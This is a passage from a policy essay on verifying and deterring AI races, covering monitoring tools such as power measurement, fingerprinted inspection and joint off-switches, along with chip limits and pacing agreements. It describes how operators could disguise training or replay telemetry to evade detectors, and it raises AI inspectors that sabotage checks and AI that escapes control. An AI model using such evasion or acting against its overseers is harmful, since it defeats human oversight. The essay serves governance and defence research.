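Arnold's second reason is that a breakthrough may come too fast, and the third is that there are many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, several more are in allied European countries, and some laboratories spread their work over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI will eventually help verify what scattered projects are doing, but Arnold objects that the tools may arrive too late.

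Missing some laboratories hinders a search for a single recursion more than it hinders a measurement of gradual progress. Analysts who can study ten of a country's twelve laboratories can probably estimate how advanced its AI industry is, unless the other two are far ahead. But a recursion may be happening in one of the two they can't study.

Arnold's last reason is that spying itself pushes states to hide their progress. A spy with enough access to see how far a rival has come can also steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which the spy is doing. States will therefore tighten their secrecy, and may spread false information that makes their progress look slower than it is.

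According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a regime like MAIM largely requires laboratories secure enough to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. A company that improves its defenses against thieves may therefore leave a foreign government with less evidence and more reason to worry.

### When most alarms are false

Arnold describes two ways verification could fail. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, so the United States would not respond.

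False alarms can be common even when the test is good. Suppose 2% of 1,000 AI projects are running a recursion, and a test catches 90% of the recursions but wrongly flags 5% of the other projects. The test would flag 67 projects, and 49 of them would not be running a recursion.

| | In a recursion | Not in a recursion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
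| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit 49 projects that were not in a recursion in order to stop 18 that were. A pass is much more reliable than an alarm, since a project that passes has only about a 0.2% chance of being in a recursion.

Alarms become more reliable as recursions become more common. If 20% of the projects were in a recursion, about 82% of the alarms would be real. So a government would have the weakest grounds for acting on an alarm when recursions were rare, which is also when stopping one would do most to preserve the balance of power. Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a government tested an innocent project every month and the results were independent, the project would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

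The harm from these errors depends on how the government responds to an alarm. With the numbers in the table, attacking on a single alarm makes sense only if the benefit of stopping a real recursion is at least 2.7 times the harm of a wrongful attack. Few governments would judge the benefit to be that large if a wrongful attack could start a nuclear war. If the government instead demands an inspection, a mistake does it little harm. An inspection that is independent of the first test and equally accurate would confirm about 16 of the 18 recursions and wrongly flag only two or three of the 49 innocent projects, so about 87% of the remaining alarms would be real.

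A second test also lets two more recursions go undetected, and it takes time that a fast recursion might not allow. The two tests may not be independent, because a data center full of coding agents could cause both to give a wrong result for the same reason.

With a gradual scale, inspectors are less likely to mistake an innocent project for a dangerous one, but they will nearly always be slightly wrong. Suppose research at a laboratory is 2.4 times as fast as before, and inspectors put it at 2.6. If the rule allows anything up to 2.5, their error makes a lawful project a target. If the rule instead requires a pause of one week for every tenth above 2, the error lengthens the pause from four weeks to six. The laboratory would object, but no state would start a war over the difference. A graded response therefore makes errors less harmful and reduces the pressure to attack on weak evidence.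 But it would be dangerously mild if research were about to speed up tenfold.

### Threats that need the transparency they seek

The 2025 proposal suggests using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, so that states would not have to rely on spying alone. David Abecassis of MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs a red line it can monitor before it can make the threat. If it can monitor the line only with the help of inspections, it needs the inspections before it can make the threat meant to secure them.

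A state could escape the circle by threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as other data centers or targets outside the industry. Abecassis thinks such threats would be unprecedented and that the rival would have reason to resist them as blackmail. A state that obtained inspections this way would also have to be very suspicious of the results.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and sabotage, which each state can carry out alone, and develop into a system of international verification. They doubt that governments would hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, but think pressure from rivals could provide one. Once inspections were working, states could use them to enforce earlier and more precise red lines.

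This breaks the circle if spies can learn enough to justify the first demand, which doesn't require proof of a recursion. A state that sees a rival assembling a huge cluster could ask what it is for and impose a mild penalty for refusing an inspection, rather than for the recursion itself. A refusal is easy to observe but ambiguous, because a peaceful country might refuse in order to protect its trade secrets. The defenders' answer therefore works better for a regime that starts with small penalties than for one that relies on missile strikes.

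Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why a country might refuse inspections. They argue that arms control is feasible when inspectors can tell military technology from civilian technology, or when the technology is isolated enough that inspecting it reveals little else. For example, an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns hardly anything about the country's conventional forces. They place AI in a "dead zone" where neither condition holds. The same model might plan deliveries for a retailer and supply routes for an army. To find out whether it does, inspectors might have to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

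MAIM depends on distinguishing AI research from customer use, rather than military use from civilian use, but research and customer use are just as entangled when research agents and customers share the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that outsiders will see major breakthroughs fairly clearly, because companies have commercial reasons to announce them. That assumption is less safe now that companies increasingly use unreleased models internally. Vaynman and Volpe's strongest point is about secrecy, which some newer tools aim to address by letting inspectors check a project without learning how it works.

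### How the proposed tools work

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. Under one proposal, each chip would reply to messages from trusted servers, using a secret key that other chips don't have. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a reply arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers narrow down its location. This method doesn't show what the chip is doing, and it doesn't work on older chips that lack the feature.

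Governments could also track new chips from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. That concentration would make tracking practical, but tracking new chips would not reveal those already hidden.

Inspectors would also want to know what kind of work the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could not reliably recognize training by its more precise arithmetic, because developers have also trained large models with low precision. They think inspectors might instead watch whether the numbers that make up a model keep changing in memory, and that a working method could be less than three years away.

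Power use has given the best results so far. In a training step, a chip runs the model forward, works backward to compute how each part contributed to the errors, and then updates the model. Inference only runs the model forward. During the update, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use dips briefly.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each with a detector trained on the other three. Three of the disguises were detected at least 99% of the time,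 and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for a dip in the recorded signal raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A probe like this belongs to the inspector and needs physical access to the chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) avoided that in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* by using the readings that chips already report about themselves. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, their method averaged about 98% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise, but caught the hardest one only 43% of the time. The larger weakness is that the operator's own software supplies the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay readings from innocent work.

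A meter on the whole building's power supply would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. When thousands of chips train one model together, they start and finish each step at the same time, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting that rhythm in simulated data. The method caught at least 96% of training runs when operators did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight ways of hiding defeated it, and in its strongest form that one concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Watching for a whole day still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale trials, an operator who hid this way needed 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model.

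The daily measurement also reduces false alarms. A meter that checked for violations every five minutes and was wrong 1% of the time would wrongly flag a compliant data center about three times a day.

These are strong results for a young field, although they come from one chip and from simulations. They would help most with a ban on large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would support such a ban by slowing the connections between chips, because large-scale training requires chips to exchange data constantly. But none of this shows whether people or AIs are directing the research. In a recursion, the work of thousands of AI researchers would register as inference, and the large training runs would look like any others.

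### Inspection that reveals only a verdict

To recognize automated research, somebody has to read what the AIs are doing. Scher proposes that AI could do the reading, checking a company's code, experiment records and the text going in and out of its models, and report only violations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with a related difficulty, which is how to stop an operator from altering the records when neither side trusts the other's hardware. Put together with other proposals, an inspection might go like this:

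1. A device at the edge of the cluster computes a fingerprint of all the data going in and out. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, and it does not reveal what the data say.
2. The inspectors receive the fingerprints and choose some periods at random.
3. The operator loads the data for those periods onto a sealed machine on site, which checks them against the fingerprints.
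4. An AI that both governments have examined reads the data. It may also rerun some of the work to confirm that the declared model really produced it.
5. The machine reports whether it found prohibited research, and then erases everything else.

The inspectors could read a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If prohibited research made up only 1% of the work, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some. In a recursion the share would be much larger, and at 20%, 14 samples would give the same chance.

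The same samples could be used to estimate how much of the work was AI research. If the true share was 20%, an estimate from 300 samples would typically be off by about two percentage points. The AI classifying the samples would have to be accurate, though. If it mistook 5% of ordinary programming for AI research, it would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 samples from a company doing only ordinary programming. The two governments would have to agree on how many flagged samples justified an alarm.

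A threshold regime also protects secrets better, because a pass-or-fail result reveals less than a measured level. If a company passes, its rival learns only that the company is below the threshold. If the inspection reports that AI does 62% of the company's research, the rival learns how far ahead or behind it is, which may be what the company most wants to hide. Replacing the number with a series of yes-or-no questions would not help for long, because seven well-chosen questions are enough to place a value on a scale of 100. Reporting in a few broad bands would reveal less but would miss small increases.

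Scher also notes that the operator might trick the AI inspector, that the inspector might do its job badly or try to sabotage the process, and that outsiders would have to confirm that every required review took place. Hendrycks and Khoja describe recent work on inspections as early but promising, which seems fair for power measurement. AI inspection of a rival's research is less developed. Companies' own use of AI to review code is only a partial precedent, because they trust the reviewer and want it to succeed.

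All these methods apply to chips that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without human experts. A state could develop new methods at a small hidden site and then use them on its large declared clusters. Inspectors might catch the state at that second stage by checking whether training on the declared clusters used any new and unexplained method.

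### Tools for an event and tools for a level

Several of the tools suit a gradual scale at least as well as a threshold.

| Tool | Could it catch the start of a recursion? | Could it measure a gradual rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and locating chips | No, though missing chips would justify questions | Yes, in total computing capacity |
| Measuring power use | Only the training that goes with it | Yes, in the share of chips used for training |
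| AI review of code and model use | Yes, on known chips | Yes, in the share of AI work that is research |
| Testing models | Late, if at all | Yes, in capability, if inspectors get the newest models |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Yes, while people still work on the project | Only roughly |
| Auditors inside the company | Yes, if they see who makes the decisions | Yes, in the pace of research and AI's share of it |

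No row measures danger directly. A country can have many chips but use them mostly to serve customers, or automate its research and still advance slowly. A useful scale would probably combine capacity, the share of research that AI does and the pace of progress, much as breakout time combined several facts about Iran's uranium. Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on AI's share of research and the pace of progress, and suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. Their proposal is mainly for domestic regulators, but two governments that each collected such figures at home could exchange them.

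METR's study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of such auditing. Anthropic cooperated, but the study still left the speed of research quite uncertain. A Chinese inspector in California or an American one in Hangzhou would start with less access, and the company's government might want the measured speed to be low.

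## Deterrence and stability without a sharp threshold

Governments can make war over AI less likely without agreeing on where danger begins. They could limit something they can count, such as chips, to a level well below any plausible danger point. They could also make AI projects harder to attack, make falling behind less frightening, or agree on how fast to advance. Some of these measures could be added to MAIM, but others conflict with it, mainly because MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to attack.

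### Limits on chips

MIRI's David Abecassis would keep the threat of attack but tie it to a much earlier threshold. States would deter each other from making advanced chips, or from gathering enough of them in data centers to develop frontier AI, so nobody would get as far as automating AI research. The idea is older than MAIM. In a 2023 TIME article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI and said its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data center.

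With a line this early, nobody has to know where the danger starts, as long as it starts above the line. Outsiders can see large data centers and count chips as they leave the factory. The effects of an attack on the chip supply might also last longer than those of an attack on data centers. The earlier estimate that losing every data center would set a country back only a year assumed that factories kept delivering chips. If a country's computing capacity normally doubles every year and deliveries stop for three years, the country has an eighth of the capacity it would otherwise have had. But most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, so destroying them would harm a third party and probably the attacker's own economy.

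Abecassis accepts that an early line would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The loss could be large, because a chip that runs medical software counts as much toward the limit as one that runs research agents. If a company had 80,000 chips serving customers and 20,000 for training and experiments, and a limit cut its total to 50,000, it could keep all its research going and drop more than 60% of its service to customers. The limit might then hardly slow AI research, despite the large loss to the public.

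Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an August 2026 blog post, proposes a milder version. The United States and China would limit the gigawatts of new data centers they add, so existing services could continue. The post argues that recursive self-improvement depends so heavily on new capacity that even a coarse limit would delay it significantly. Gigawatts are easy to count, but a limit on them could miss small hidden sites. One gigawatt powers about a million H100 chips, so a site with 10,000 would use only 1% of that. The limit also wouldn't account for newer chips doing more computing with the same power.

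Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on computing, because developers learn to do more with the same chips. Suppose that with today's algorithms, AI would become dangerous at *m* times the permitted amount of computing, and that algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. Developers could then build dangerous AI within the limit after log *m* / log *g* years.

| Margin below the danger point | Algorithms improve 2 times a year | 3 times a year | 10 times a year |
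|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Governments could preserve the margin by lowering the limit. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 33,000 after one year, 11,000 after two and 3,700 after three. By then a forbidden data center could be smaller than the ones that satellite searches have missed, and the limit would have lost its main advantage, that outsiders could check it.

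A limit might also slow the improvement of algorithms, since researchers need chips for their experiments. If algorithms became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, a tenfold margin would last almost six years. But a limit can't rule out a recursion. In the earlier model of software progress, which assumed a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could still make their software a thousand times more efficient in about three years if *r* was 1.2. If a smaller stock of chips made each step take twice as long, they would need about six years.

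With an early line, a government would also find it hard to justify attacking a data center slightly larger than the limit. Abecassis asks why states aren't already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from restricting chip exports. One likely answer is that no government feels threatened enough yet. If so, a threat to bomb an oversized data center would be hard to believe, while a threat to withhold chips would be more believable because governments already restrict chip exports.

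### A line that moves by agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to hold talks that "clarify and evolve redlines", so that states can draw them earlier and more precisely as inspections improve. States might, for example, start by forbidding the full automation of research and later limit the share that AI does.

Under this approach, governments can be wrong about where the danger lies, as long as they discover the mistake and move the line in time. How much time they have depends on the pace of AI research. If their safety margin equals one year of progress at today's pace, negotiators could meet once a year. If a recursion made research ten times faster, they would have to meet about every five weeks, with new measurements from inspectors each time. A moving line therefore suits a gradual rise in danger better than a sudden one, unless states move it to a safe place before AI reaches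 the threshold.

The leading country will also want to raise the limit as it gets close. Each increase may look harmless, but four increases of 20% would more than double the limit. Salami tactics would then continue through negotiation, with the rival agreeing to each small step.

If the old limit stays in force when talks fail, a country with rapidly improving algorithms can stall the talks and keep advancing under that limit. If the limit instead tightens automatically each year unless both governments agree to relax it, the country that wants to go faster has a reason to negotiate.

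Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest off-switches under joint control. In one possible design, chips in declared data centers would work only with a coded permit that both governments had to renew every week. If either government refused, the chips would stop within a week.

Stopping a project this way would kill nobody, and the project could resume if the alarm proved false. It would also reduce the pressure to act early. A government has to hurry if it fears its missiles or hackers will soon be useless, but the power to withhold permits would let it wait a little longer. It would keep that power even if a rival attacked the government's own AI, much as a country with missile submarines can still retaliate after a first strike. The government could not wait forever, because the rival's AI might eventually find a way around the permits.

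The two governments would have to decide who could use the switch. If either could use it alone, it would be a weapon in a trade dispute or at the start of a war, since the same chips may serve banks and hospitals. If both had to agree, the country with the dangerous project could refuse. As a compromise, each government could impose four one-week pauses a year. The rival would lose at most about 8% of its working time, but during a recursion the pauses would give negotiators an extra month.

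An off-switch works best if there is a danger threshold, because a government may need to use it only once, on a project it can identify. If the danger rises gradually, the two governments could instead issue permits for only some of the chips, which would slow a project without stopping it. Neither method works on hidden chips or on chips that can run without permits.

### Resilient Equilibrium

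Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he worries less about a sudden shift in power than about a long series of separate incidents. A terrorist might use AI to design a pathogen, hackers might use it to attack a power grid, or a model might cause unintended harm. Few of these dangers would come from another great power, and an American attack on Chinese data centers would do little to prevent them.

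Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and would cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as biological weapons made with AI. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States would therefore also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, so that it could trace attacks and see which fields were advancing fastest, and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would become more resilient by dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep working during a disruption.

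Staying level is probably the most important of these measures for preventing war, since a state that expects to keep up has no reason to attack before it falls behind. But if both states try to make sure they stay level, they may end up racing. Suppose each can estimate its rival's computing capacity only to within 20%, and builds 20% more than its estimate to be safe. After each has responded to the other twice, the larger program will have doubled. If the error and the safety margin were both 5%, it would have grown by about 22%. Better intelligence would therefore make it much easier to stay level without a race.

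The promise not to attack is less dependable, because a government that expects to lose its independence has a strong reason to break it, even if it had little reason to do so while the two countries were evenly matched. The promise could still be useful in calmer times by giving officials on both sides less reason to prepare attacks or expect them.

Mazarr says the strategy has "shock absorbers" in case a crisis feels more like a brink than a gradual path. One is the ability to retaliate in many ways, so that a country with superintelligence could not expect to attack without being punished. That would help against a government that controlled its superintelligence, but not against an AI that nobody controlled. If a rival began a reckless recursion, a country that kept its promise would have given up one means of stopping it.

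Resilience is useful even if nobody plans an attack. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) treats competition in AI as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex technological systems will have accidents even in normal operation. Suppose AI adds 10% a year to one country's income and accidents take away 4%, while a more careful country gains 8% and loses 1%. If they start with equal incomes, the careful country's income will be about 10% higher after ten years.

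This supports Mazarr if accidents are frequent and countries can recover from them. It is little comfort if one accident could end the marathon.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AI develops, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward. Its goal is neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. The name recalls the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear force could ride out an attack didn't have to fire at the first warning.

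Besides making the AI industry more resilient, the United States would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Losing the race would then be less disastrous, which would reduce the motive for preventive war. In the earlier calculation, a declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 60% to 10%, and peace could not hold if this happened within three years. If countermeasures kept the chance from falling below 20%, peace could barely hold even if the shift took only two years.

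China might also fall behind, and Chinese countermeasures would then reduce its motive to attack in the same way. An American government that wanted stability might therefore have to tolerate Chinese defenses against the best American weapons, a policy that would be hard to justify in Washington.

Countermeasures also take time. Engineers have a chance to respond to each new weapon if AI advances gradually, but if a recursion produces many within months, the United States may have to rely on defenses it already has, including its nuclear weapons. Like Resilient Equilibrium, the strategy offers little protection from an AI that has escaped control.

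In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says a country can prevent an attack on its AI in three ways. It can protect the AI, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker. He thinks a sensible strategy will combine them.

A country has to protect its AI before an attack, and the attacker can then look for whatever is still unprotected. Protection is also less useful against attacks that have little downside for the attacker. Suppose that stopping a project would be worth 100 to the attacker. If a missile strike has a downside of 20, including the risk of war, it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. A cyberattack with a downside of 1 is worthwhile even at a 2% chance.

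Retaliation may therefore be a cheaper way to deter an attack. But Mueller points out that threatening to damage the attacker's AI in return would not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker program to stop the leader's. The victim would have to threaten something the attacker values more, and it would need to know who had attacked. Mueller considers the ability to trace covert attacks clearly desirable because it strengthens deterrence without threatening anyone who hasn't attacked.

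Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Countries could share technology, collaborate on research or open their projects to outsiders. Mueller says these benefits work best if they are ongoing and depend on good behavior. He also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, since the rival's fear depends on what it believes. Such restraint would be useful with or without a threshold, but AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate when seeking investors.

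### Whether AI should be easy or hard to attack

Measures that protect an AI project from an unjustified attack also protect it from the attacks that MAIM relies on. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." If a government moves its data centers underground and tightly secures its networks, for example, its rivals can no longer count on sabotaging a bid for dominance.

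The conflict extends to where countries should build data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want them away from cities, but Mueller notes that a country could put likely targets near civilians to convince an attacker that a strike would lead to escalation. This might prevent an attack, but it would make one much worse if deterrence failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily hardened race for superintelligence would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. Mueller answers part of this concern by pointing out that most protective measures give a country little power to attack anyone. That is true of a bank's backup servers, but it is less reassuring if the measures protect a project for recursive AI self-improvement that might give a country a strategic monopoly, because the danger comes from the project itself.

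Hardening can also create a preventive window, even if AI itself is improving smoothly. A rival that sees a country digging an underground data center can estimate when its own missiles will stop being useful, and may decide to attack before then. The risk would be lower if two countries hardened their projects slowly and at the same time than if one rushed to make itself invulnerable.

MAIM and its alternatives are easier to justify if they apply to different parts of the AI industry. Governments could protect the services that hospitals, banks and armies depend on, while leaving the largest research clusters open to inspection and mild disruption. Joint off-switches would further reduce the conflict between defense and deterrence, because a country could defend its data centers against missiles and hackers and still let its rival pause them.

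If the danger begins with an intelligence recursion, states would know which clusters to leave vulnerable. If the danger rises gradually, the important research could be spread across hundreds of ordinary sites, and MAIM would require a whole industry to remain vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make its AI vulnerable enough to reassure China, since the industry is large, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies. Protecting such an industry from a panicked attack would weaken MAIM less than protecting the clusters needed for a recursion, because sabotage could not have stopped the whole industry.

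### Agreements on pace

States could also negotiate how fast AI should advance. In 2026 this idea gained support from people who build the most advanced systems. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. A credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

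In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Sam Altman also said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

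Other proposals went further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, had called for a verified slowdown to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its plan, companies in several countries would advance slowly and reveal everything except their model weights. In September, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework immediately, with third-party checks, because governments might act too slowly.

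An agreement on pace does not require a known danger point. It limits how quickly one country can pull ahead, the factor that matters most for preventive war. It also works despite some cheating. Suppose both countries agree to make no more than a year's normal progress each year, and inspectors can't detect a country that goes 10% faster. The cheater would gain about five weeks a year, or six months over five years. A secret recursion could gain years of progress in six months, so inspectors would still need to be able to detect one.

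A long slowdown could also extend the ambiguous period before AGI, which Sarah Kreps considers the most dangerous. This objection is weaker against a slowdown with extensive transparency than against one based on promises.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a more limited approach. The government would specify when automated AI research was likely to pose severe risks. If research passed that point, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This approach needs a threshold, but an error in setting it would do far less harm than under a policy of missile strikes. It also differs from a limit set in gigawatts, since the post describes broad bans on new data centers as poorly reasoned.

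Diplomacy has so far produced much less than these proposals ask for. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, but made no major breakthroughs. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

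A government whose training run has failed, or whose power grid is under attack by unknown AI agents, could use the incident channel to ask its rival about the failure or attack before retaliating. The rival might lie, but even a denial gives officials a reason to investigate. The channel is useful whether danger arrives suddenly or gradually.

Any agreement on pace also needs a way to discourage cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would not accept voluntary halts unless they could detect and stop violations, and see MAIM as a way to do both. Sabotage would then enforce a rule that both governments had accepted, so it would be easier to justify to allies than an attack over a limit that one government had set alone.

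In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a more unusual penalty. Governments and companies would publicly agree that anyone who broke an AI agreement should lose more than they had gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this from its training data and, if it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, might punish the people who had cheated to build it. The penalty has to be larger than the gain because it might never come. If cheating is worth 100, the penalty must be more than 200 when the chance of punishment is 50%, and more than 1,000 when the chance is 10%.

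Manheim accepts that the proposal is not enough for safety and that countries would still have to negotiate the rules. If AI capabilities rose gradually, countries could disagree about whether anyone had broken those rules. The proposal also assumes that cheaters would build an AI fair enough to punish them, but they would presumably try to build a loyal one. If they failed, the AI would judge and penalize governments on its own authority, which many people would regard as a loss of control in itself.

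The table compares the designs under the threshold picture and the gradual picture.

| Design | If danger arrives at a threshold | If danger rises gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips or data centers | Works while the threshold stays above the limit, but better algorithms may lower the threshold unnoticed | Gives both sides a number to check, but they have to keep lowering it |
| Red line that moves by agreement | Works if states move it early enough; talks may be too slow during a recursion | Allows corrections, but many small increases can add up |
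| Joint off-switch | Can stop a known project quickly and reversibly | Can slow projects in part, though frequent use would cause disputes |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Offers little against a reckless recursion, and the promise not to attack may fail | Fits well if both countries can stay level without racing |
| AGI Rideout | Makes losing the race less disastrous, but new weapons may outpace defenses | Gives engineers time to develop countermeasures |
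| Agreement on pace | Works if inspectors can find a secret recursion | Tolerates small errors and minor cheating |
| Standing penalty for defection | A secret recursion would be a clear violation, but punishment may come too late | States may disagree about who has broken the rules |
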